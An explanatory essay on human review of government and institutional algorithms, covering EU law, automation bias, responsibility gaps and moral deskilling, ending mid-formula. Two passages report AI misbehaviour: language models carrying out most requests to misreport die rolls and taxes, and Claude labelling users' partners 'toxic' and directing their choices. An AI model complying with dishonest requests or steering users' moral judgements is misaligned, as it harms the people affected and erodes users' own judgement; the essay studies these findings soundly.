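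Other critics object that even a perfect prediction could not replace a family's conversation about what their mother cared about, because that conversation is also a way of looking after her and coming to terms with what is happening. Many patients seem to want their families involved. In a 2000 study by Christina Puchalski and colleagues, more than 70 percent of seriously ill or elderly patients said they would rather have their family and doctor decide about resuscitation than have their own stated preferences followed. A doctor who followed an accurate prediction over the family's objections would be overriding what these patients wanted.

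This is a strong objection to letting the predictor decide, but a weaker one to letting the family see its prediction. Wendler and Rid found in a 2011 review that at least a third of relatives who made such decisions suffered emotionally, often for months or years. A prediction might reassure a daughter that she isn't abandoning her father by stopping treatment. It might also put pressure on her, because if she disagreed with a prediction given with 85 percent confidence, she might blame herself for whatever happened next.

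The case for using a predictor is strongest for patients with no relatives or friends to speak for them. It would not displace a family discussion, and the decision would otherwise often fall to a doctor or court-appointed guardian who has never spoken with the patient.

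## Does human review keep judgement and responsibility with people?

Lawmakers worried about decision algorithms usually require human review. In Medicare's pilot, for example, a clinician must review every refusal. The reviewer should catch mistakes, including cases where the algorithm applied its rule correctly but the rule gives the wrong result for an unusual person. The reviewer should also be able to answer for the decision. A clerk who signs whatever the computer produces neither catches mistakes nor can answer for the decision, but may still get the blame when something goes wrong.

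### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

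EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. That word leaves a loophole, because an institution could have an employee press a button at the end. European regulators closed part of it with guidance that token review doesn't count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court similarly found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in decisions to shut drivers out of its app over suspected fraud.

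It is harder to say who made a decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman whom a lender had turned down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

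The court held that a score can itself be a decision. It read "decision" broadly, as any act that significantly affects someone, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The score therefore significantly affected the applicant, even if a person at the bank formally refused the loan.

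The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally doesn't know how the score works.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that the ruling rests on a finding of fact about how banks behave. The same score might count as a decision at a bank that always follows it and as advice at one that often departs from it. This seems right, since we can learn little about who decides from an official label such as "advisory". The Dane County judge, who departed from the pretrial recommendation in more than 30 percent of cases, was clearly still deciding. But the test also gives institutions a reason to show that their staff sometimes overrule a score, whether or not they do so in the right cases.

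A second ruling dealt with what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which of their data the assessment used and how. One suitable way to explain this is to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Such explanations also help with review, since the applicant is often the person most likely to notice an error on file.

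Article 14 of the AI Act, a separate EU law from 2024, is intended to regulate the quality of human review. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many of those used for welfare benefits, credit, policing and courts. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

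These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such changes.

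Article 22 might change too. The European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025, but an early draft by the member states appears to have dropped the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own.

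### How often people follow a wrong machine

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. They distinguish errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students flew a simple simulator with gauges that were always right, and half of them also had a computer that was usually right about when to act. When the computer gave no warning of a problem, students with the computer responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those using the gauges alone. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

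Training doesn't remove the tendency to trust automated warnings too much. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. All of them shut the engine down, although the same pilots said in interviews that such a warning would not be enough on its own to justify doing so. Some later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown.

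In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found a similar pattern in medicine. They asked 27 radiologists to sort breast scans into standard categories of suspicion, and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, and made 12 of the 40 in the main test wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
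|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. A good system would make far fewer mistakes than this one, but each would probably be harder to catch, because people check less carefully when a machine has proved reliable.

Officials may sometimes be less gullible. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people followed advice from an algorithm no more than the same advice from a human expert. In one of them, participants were more likely to accept advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This didn't happen when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants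 soon after the childcare benefits scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, automation bias depends partly on what has recently made reviewers wary, and their alertness may fade.

### Reviewing a claim in 1.2 seconds

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published in March 2023 by the investigative newsroom ProPublica, describes a system called PxDx used by Cigna, a large American health insurer. PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna would pay for in that condition. If the two didn't match, the system sent the claim to one of Cigna's doctors to refuse. The doctors could sign these refusals in batches without opening a patient's file.

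Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to submit fifty refusals. Many American states expect a doctor to make medical judgements about coverage, and formally a doctor had made each of these decisions.

Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine, inexpensive services, and that no one went without care because the patients had already been treated. But those patients could still be billed. PxDx was a simple matching rule, so nobody could blame the speed of the reviews on an AI system too complex for doctors to understand.

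The 1.2 seconds show that the doctors were not exercising medical judgement, but most of the refusals may still have been correct if Cigna's list was sensible. In that case, Cigna could have said openly that it was applying a rule, and defended the rule. The doctor's signature made the refusal look like a judgement about the patient, which would have made it harder for the patient to see what to contest.

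### When review makes decisions better

A reviewer can also make things worse by overturning decisions that were right. Let *e* be the share of the algorithm's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of right decisions that the reviewer spoils. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

so review reduces the number of errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *w* × (1 − *e*). Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60 percent of these leaves 20 wrong decisions. But if the same reviewer also overturns 4 percent of the 950 right decisions, that adds 38 more, and the total rises from 50 to 58. The more accurate the algorithm, the more careful the reviewer has to be. This helps to explain why 90 percent of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues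 did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it.

The count gives every error equal weight, but errors often aren't equally bad. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are all refusals of treatment, and that refusing someone who needs it is five times as bad as paying for someone who doesn't. The reviewer has then secured treatment for 30 patients who needed it and approved 38 unnecessary payments, so the review is well worth having. An institution has to decide how bad each kind of error is before it can judge its reviewers or set a threshold.

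Some reviewers catch a machine's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score before deciding whether to investigate. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score, and nobody noticed at first. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were more likely to depart from the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, so they had good evidence besides the score.

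This suggests that reviewers need independent information. Dutch civil servants who checked high-scoring childcare claims didn't have enough, because the system gave no reason for the score. They knew the system had flagged a family but not what to look for. Reviewers also need to take time to use the information, which Cigna's doctors did not do.

Reviewers need to be able to overrule an algorithm in practice as well as formally. The aged care assessors in Australia and the nurses in Arkansas could not change the algorithm's result at all. At Polish job centres, a computer sorted unemployed people into three groups from 2014, which determined the help they could receive. Staff could move someone to another group, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. Staff said that they lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors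 or thought the computer was more objective. The low rate is unlikely to mean that the computer was nearly always right, since it used a short questionnaire with three possible outcomes.

Incentives also affect how many errors people make. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that simulator participants made fewer errors of both kinds when told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Making participants accountable for their response times didn't help. Insurers and welfare agencies often measure their staff on speed. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, told ProPublica in 2024 that managers had pressed her to work through cases faster.

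Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily catch more errors. In flight simulators, crews of two were no better than individuals at catching the computer's failures. Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm a match when a system identifies someone from a distance, for example by their face. This European rule may work better because the two people have to check separately, so neither can assume that the other has looked.

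Laws rarely require evidence that review works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that ordinary compliance tests can't easily check whether oversight is effective, and that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but vaguer oversight duties. *Automation bias in the AI Act* questions whether the European duty to keep reviewers aware of this bias can be enforced, and argues that a law aimed at suppliers doesn't deal adequately with the design and working conditions that cause it. Even if a supplier adds an on-screen warning, the agency still decides how many cases reviewers must finish each week.

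Agencies could borrow a method from airports, where security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and record how many the screeners spot. A welfare office could likewise mix invented files into its reviewers' work. It could use files with known errors to measure *c* and files that the algorithm had judged correctly to measure *w*. The office would then learn what share of errors its reviewers catch, without affecting any real claimant.

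### Does the requirement protect bad systems?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules requiring human review can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies from around the world. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and some require officials to be meaningfully involved. Green argues that all three kinds rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests they do badly. In his view, the policies therefore make it acceptable for governments to use flawed algorithms without fixing them, and allow agencies and suppliers to pass responsibility to front-line staff.

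The Loomis case fits this argument well. The Wisconsin court allowed judges to use a secret formula at sentencing largely because they would weigh its score alongside other facts. Without a judge, the court would have had to ask whether the formula was good enough to influence a prison sentence. Having a judge involved made that question seem less urgent, although the judge couldn't inspect the formula either.

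Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify doing so and provide evidence that the planned form of review works. The public could then examine and reject the plan. This would have stopped Robodebt if the agency had described the scheme honestly. It would also slow down useful systems. Agencies don't have to prove that their existing staff make good decisions, though the record of unaided bail judges suggests that perhaps they should.

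The Allegheny result partly answers Green, because it shows that review can work under suitable conditions. His evidence also doesn't support abolishing review. Ending the legal promise of review would not help someone like Sarah Meredith, the liver patient who found that no one could reconsider her score. She would benefit from a reviewer with the power to change the result.

### The responsibility gap

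If human review fails and an algorithm harms someone, there may be nobody we can fairly blame, according to *The responsibility gap* (2004) by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. Matthias starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. With a traditional machine, the manufacturer is responsible for defects and the operator for misuse. But some machines keep learning after they leave the factory. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building. The manufacturer can't foresee what the lift will learn and the operator can't inspect what it has learned, so neither has enough control, and the machine itself can't be to blame. Matthias thought that society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of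 the harm they cause.

Few of the systems that governments and courts use fit this description. COMPAS and the liver formula gave the same answer to the same inputs until somebody changed them. Robodebt used arithmetic, and its officials had legal warnings. The Dutch childcare model did learn from new results, but the tax authority chose not to check whom it was selecting. The difficulty in these cases is much older than computers. Political theorists call it the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that each can blame someone else.

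Matthias's critics reply that even when a system is truly unpredictable, someone chose to use it. A tiger's owner can't predict when it will bite, but we hold the owner responsible for the bite because they chose to keep a tiger. Deborah Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that a responsibility gap appears only if designers, buyers and lawmakers arrange matters so that nobody has to answer for the outcome, and that they can arrange them differently.

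The reply works best for duties to explain, repair and compensate. An institution can owe someone an explanation and a refund even if no employee did anything wrong, as the SCHUFA ruling and Australia's repayments show. The reply works less well for blame, because a victim may want to know who caused the harm, and learning that a department has paid compensation out of taxes doesn't quite tell them. The law can also create a gap in responsibility even when no AI is involved. Judicial immunity protected the judge in *Phillips v. Parlade* from the lawsuit whether or not an AI system had written her ruling.

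### Who gets the blame

When an automated system fails, people often find someone to blame, but it may be the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of its cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly with conflicting instrument readings. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

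In a similar later case, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was at fault for looking at a phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture. The company had given her the dull job of watching a machine that rarely needed intervention, and automation bias is worst in those conditions.

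Elish's evidence consists of a few well-known accidents, so it can't show how common the pattern is. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Edmond Awad and colleagues, 2020) provides some experimental support for the pattern. A welfare officer who signs 200 computer-generated decisions a day could easily end up in the same position as the safety driver.

The person nearest the decision can also escape blame, as Albright suggested Kentucky judges did when they followed a lenient recommendation. Whether people attract or escape blame may depend on their status and on whether they followed the advice. A judge whose decision turns out to be wrong can point to the official recommendation as an excuse, unless he or she overruled it. If reviewers expect this, they have a selfish reason to agree with the algorithm, whatever they think of the case.

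### Could a gap be welcome?

John Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, argues that we shouldn't always try to close a responsibility gap. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers tragic choices, in which important values conflict and every option wrongs someone. For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it must leave one to die. People cope with such choices by denying that anything was lost, which is dishonest, by accepting the guilt, which can be crushing, or by giving the decision to somebody else, which normally moves the burden to that person. A machine would make the decision without suffering. Danaher concludes that delegating a tragic choice to a machine could therefore be worthwhile, though he recognises that this has costs too.

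This argument is humane, and anyone who has made such a decision about a relative may find it compelling, but it applies to few of the cases discussed so far. Billing Australians for debts they didn't owe, for example, involved no tragic choice. Even when livers are scarce, delegation moves the choice to the formula's designers, who make it in advance for thousands of strangers. That may well be easier to bear, but the designers still owe those patients an explanation. A lottery would also spare the doctor from choosing, and it wouldn't suggest to the losing patient that a formula had rated her life as worth less.

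The benefit Danaher describes carries a danger, because a machine that relieves people of guilt for decisions nobody could make well may also relieve them of guilt for decisions they should not make at all.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested something close to this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025). Their 13 studies had more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and reported the result. They earned more for reporting a higher number, so they could make extra money by lying.

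When participants reported the die rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest. Others had to instruct a machine to report for them by writing explicit rules (such as what to report after rolling a three), choosing the examples from which it would learn, or setting a dial between maximising accuracy and maximising profit. About 75 percent of those who wrote rules were honest. Honesty was lower among those who chose examples, and lowest among those who used the dial, at 12 to 16 percent. The dial let people seek profit without explicitly telling the machine to misreport, as a dishonest rule would require.

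The researchers also let participants write instructions in ordinary language, to either a human agent or a large language model. Participants did not consistently ask the models for more cheating than they asked of people. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, even though they could earn money by obeying, while the models carried out roughly 60 to 95 percent. Results were similar in a second game, in which people reported income for tax. Telling a model that it must not misreport in this task made it obey fewer requests to cheat, and worked better than general reminders to be ethical, but usually didn't eliminate the cheating. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

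People affected by a decision don't seem to judge it more leniently because a machine made it. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) studied 2,658 people in Britain and the United States. In one experiment, participants rated how socially appropriate it was for someone to divide £10 with a stranger in each of 11 ways, and earned a bonus if they gave the most common answer. They rated the offers as less appropriate when a language model had made them on a person's behalf, although the most common rating for each split didn't change. In a second experiment, participants found it more acceptable to reject an offer from a machine than the same offer from a person. Delegating a decision may therefore make someone feel less guilty without making the result look better to the person affected.

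### From a paid game to a government office

There are good reasons to doubt that officials would behave like participants in a die-roll game. In the game, the sums are tiny, no identifiable person is hurt, and participants never have to face a colleague or an auditor. Officials who set a harsh target usually don't keep the savings, and they may believe the target is fair, in which case they are not being dishonest.

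The game does seem to measure something real about people who work for the state. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) asked government nurses in India to report die rolls for money, and those who appeared to cheat were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. Students who cheated were also more likely to want government jobs. In Denmark, however, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) found that more honest students preferred public service, so the level of honesty the game measures among officials in one country can't be assumed in another.

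The result about the dial probably applies to real organisations better than the exact percentages do, because managers often work by setting goals. A manager who tells staff to save $1.7 billion need not mention unlawful debts, and an insurer can ask for shorter hospital stays without saying how to achieve them. Organisations could do this long before they had computers, but they needed employees to carry out the details, and some employees objected. Colleen Taylor objected to Robodebt, and Sandra Palmen objected at the Dutch tax authority.

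Neither of them succeeded, so human refusal is an unreliable safeguard. It still created a record that later investigators could use, and in the experiments it blocked more than half of the fully dishonest requests. An agency that replaces such employees with software also loses their objections. A reviewer at the end of the process can replace some of that resistance, but only if they can question the system's instructions. Checking each output against those instructions would not have helped with Robodebt, because the software did what officials had asked.

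## Do people lose moral skill when machines decide?

Colleen Taylor and Sandra Palmen objected to what their departments were doing because they could see that it was wrong. Officials might gradually lose the ability to recognize such wrongs if software made most of their decisions. Brian Green, a technology ethicist, credits this idea, called moral deskilling, to a 2015 paper by the philosopher Shannon Vallor.

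### Vallor's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what a particular situation calls for, depends on moral skills such as noticing what matters and giving it the right weight.
2. People gain and keep these skills only by using them repeatedly and getting some feedback.
3. When machines take over decisions, people have fewer occasions to use the skills.
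4. Practical wisdom will therefore decline, unless people find the practice somewhere else.

The second premise comes from Aristotle. In book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he writes that people become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre. In book VI he adds that young people can excel at geometry but not yet be practically wise, because practical wisdom concerns particular cases and they haven't met enough of them. *From data to meaning*, a 2025 article on nursing, applies this to hospitals, arguing that nurses acquire practical wisdom by repeatedly weighing up particular patients' situations and that no protocol can supply it.

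Some philosophers would reject this premise and argue that people can learn moral judgement purely by thinking and studying. *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, an Australian National University research proposal led by Seth Lazar and Claire Benn, acknowledges that this might be possible but doubts it, because judging well seems to require sensitivity to the morally relevant features of a case, and people probably need experience to develop that. A trainee can read that shame stops people from asking for help, but may still mistake an ashamed claimant's curt answers for dishonesty.

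The requirement for feedback is harder to meet in casework. A caseworker who refuses a claim may never find out what happened to the family. If Vallor is right about how moral skill develops, some casework may never have built much of it. Guilt could be one source of feedback, and machines may weaken it. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment suggesting that decision-makers can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. The experiment didn't test whether this made anyone's judgement worse.

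The Australian proposal adds a second route to deskilling that doesn't depend on Aristotle. People tend to defer to automated systems, and many of these systems give a verdict without reasons. If a high court announced only which side had won, lawyers would get better at predicting its rulings and worse at legal reasoning. The argument applies most clearly to a bare risk score. A language model does give reasons, and arguing with those reasons may give a reader some practice.

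Vallor argues in the 2015 paper that decline isn't inevitable and that technology can also raise moral skill, though market and cultural forces weren't then pushing it in that direction. Software could, for example, point out to a caseworker that a claimant missed three appointments in the month after a bereavement, and leave the decision to the caseworker. Brian Green similarly suggests that AI could train people's moral attention by filtering out distractions and highlighting ethical issues. In *Against Moral Deference*, Yang argues that even machines designed to act as moral agents could help people develop practical wisdom, given the right accountability structure.

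### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in industrial control rooms in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to human operators. The operators have to step in when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than the routine work, but they no longer do the routine work that kept them skilled. Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience.

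Suppose a caseworker decides 1,000 claims a year, of which 950 are straightforward and 50 are hard. If software takes the 950, the caseworker loses 95 percent of the practice. An experienced caseworker might still judge the hard cases well for years, but a recruit would start on them without having seen the hundreds of ordinary cases that show what is unusual about a hard one.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes the same risk for offices that use AI agents, and proposes giving people some tasks that the software could do more efficiently, so that they can still judge its work. The Australian researchers suggest sending people a random sample of each kind of decision. They also point out that moral skill would matter even if the software never failed, because a model trained on past decisions reproduces past values, and somebody has to recognise when those values should change.

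Brian Green writes that airlines leave the uneventful parts of a flight to the autopilot and have pilots do the take-offs and landings, which need the most skill. This division of work may be less safe in a welfare office that automates its easy claims. Pilots practise the difficult part on every flight, but hard welfare cases may be rare, and they differ from one another far more than landings do.

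### Four kinds of loss

People use "deskilling" for several changes that have different remedies.

| What happens | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A skill fades | A caseworker who used to assess hardship gets worse at it | Practice |
| A skill never develops | A recruit has only ever typed answers into a form | Training by people who still have the skill |
| A person has the skill but may not use it | A nurse can see that a patient needs more care but can't change the result | Authority |
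| A person stops noticing the moral question | A clerk records a missed appointment without wondering why it happened | Someone who raises the question |

A fading skill is the easiest of these failures to correct. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls it the most visible kind, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass, and says that resuming practice should in principle reverse it. A decline in moral judgement is harder to detect. Welfare offices don't usually test how well their staff recognise hardship, so they would have no earlier scores for comparison.

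Lois Forer, an American trial judge, had moral skill but was stopped from using it. Forer gave a man who had robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun less than the minimum sentence, and let him go out to work during the day so that he could support his family. Prosecutors appealed, and a higher court insisted on the minimum. Forer imposed it and resigned. A sentencing law had overridden Forer's judgement, with no computer involved.

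The nurses in Arkansas and the aged care assessors in Australia also lacked authority, but they may still have known how to judge what someone needed, and those who complained evidently did. Restoring their authority would solve the problem at once, whereas officials who had lost the skill might use the same authority badly. Losing authority can also lead to losing skill, since someone who isn't allowed to use a skill for ten years doesn't practise it.

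The most serious loss is probably the ability to notice moral questions, because people who lose it don't know that anything is missing. *Deskilling dilemma*, a 2026 article on medicine, includes this loss in its definition of moral deskilling and warns that clinicians may become less prepared to recognise when an AI suggestion conflicts with a patient's values. A doctor who is unsure how to handle such a conflict can ask a colleague, but only after noticing it.

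### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill through using AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). From then on, the same doctors worked with the software on some days and without it on others.

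The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, and compared about three months before the software arrived with three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the effect could be small or very large.

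The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but something else may have changed between September and March. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so they may have missed mostly less dangerous growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the result an early signal and identifies no other study with direct evidence on deskilling.

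Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 27 years. The doctors may instead have become less attentive, perhaps because they were used to a machine pointing things out. That would still harm patients on days without the software, but attention can recover much faster than a lost skill.

A Norwegian trial partly supports this reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

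| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, the group's rate afterwards was about the same as at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because researchers tested the Polish doctors while they were still using AI on other days, but tested the Norwegian doctors after they had stopped. However, the Norwegian trial didn't count small polyps, so it could have missed a decline in finding those.

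Software may help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors. This fits Vallor's view that technology can build skill as well as erode it.

This evidence bears on moral skill only by analogy. Spotting an adenoma is a visual task, and a laboratory can confirm what the doctor found, but no laboratory can confirm that a claimant deserved mercy. Doctors look for adenomas only at work, while everyone makes moral judgements at home too. The Polish study makes it more plausible that experts can change quickly when they share a task with a machine, but it can't show that a judge or caseworker would become less fair.

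### Asking a chatbot who is right

There is more direct evidence on how often people hand over moral judgements in private life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the conversations.

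One of their measures was "value judgment distortion potential", which means that a user hands moral judgements to the AI and so could end up with its values in place of their own. They rated it on four levels:

- **None:** the AI helps users to clarify their own values.
- **Mild:** a user occasionally asks for its opinion.
- **Moderate:** a user regularly asks it to judge right and wrong, for instance whether they are a good person.
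- **Severe:** a user systematically hands over moral judgement, for instance by saying that they trust only the AI's ethical guidance.

Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations, which would be between 150 and 1,500 in this sample. The researchers looked more closely at 7,883 conversations that were moderate or severe. In many of them, people asked whether they or their partner were in the wrong. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do, and the users seldom disagreed. When the researchers combined this measure with two others, on false beliefs and on handing over personal decisions, about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe on at least one, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

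These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have at least 10,000 severe cases among them. The researchers also found that users rated conversations more positively than usual when they had moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds. Training a chatbot to please people could therefore make the problem worse.

The study doesn't show that anyone's judgement got worse. Sharma and colleagues measured what could happen, and found no conversation in which a user had clearly adopted values that weren't their own. They could detect this only if the user said so in the same conversation, so they may have missed many cases. They also distinguish what they measured from deskilling. Someone can follow a chatbot's view on one occasion and still be able to judge for themselves. Losing a skill also need not matter, as when people with satellite navigation forget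 how to steer by the stars.

The study did not compare chatbot users with what people did before chatbots. Someone who asks Claude whether they treated their sister badly might otherwise have asked a friend or a priest, or not thought about it at all. The ratings are also rough. Claude's were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The users were private individuals, so the results are weak evidence about officials who work with a decision algorithm every day.

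### What a direct test would need

Hardly anyone has measured moral deskilling. In *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) collected 937 papers, of which 584 reported empirical research. Only 21 of the empirical papers were about recent AI tools, and these relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The review describes the literature on moral and ethical deskilling as dominated by conceptual and narrative reviews. It is notable that a search specifically for evidence of harm found so little, but this doesn't show that the harm is absent, because few researchers have looked for it.

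People's worries can't replace the missing evidence. Scientific American reported in June 2026 that 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians in an American survey feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. They may be right, but people are poor judges of their own skills, and the fourth kind of loss is by definition one they don't notice.

In die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated more while they were delegating to a machine. The experiments didn't test whether people judged worse afterwards, so they don't settle whether delegation erodes moral skill. Moral behaviour could even decline across a society without anyone losing skill. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people choose AI agents to act for them. In the model, using an agent doesn't change anyone's moral preferences, but it changes which preferences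 are advantageous, and so which become more common over time.

The Australian researchers proposed an experiment that comes closer. Participants would make moral decisions themselves, share them with a machine or leave them entirely to the machine, then have a chance to cheat on another task. This would test for an immediate effect, but an hour in a laboratory is too short to erode a skill built over years. People who cheat also usually know that it is wrong, so the second task would measure motivation more than judgement.

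A better test would take place in a real office and last for a year or more. The office would randomly assign some caseworkers to use an algorithm and others to decide without it. At the start and the end, both groups would judge the same kind of invented cases without any software. Some cases would contain a moral problem that nothing in the file pointed out, such as a debt caused by the agency's own mistake. The effect of the algorithm would be

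effect = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*B*₂ − *B*₁)

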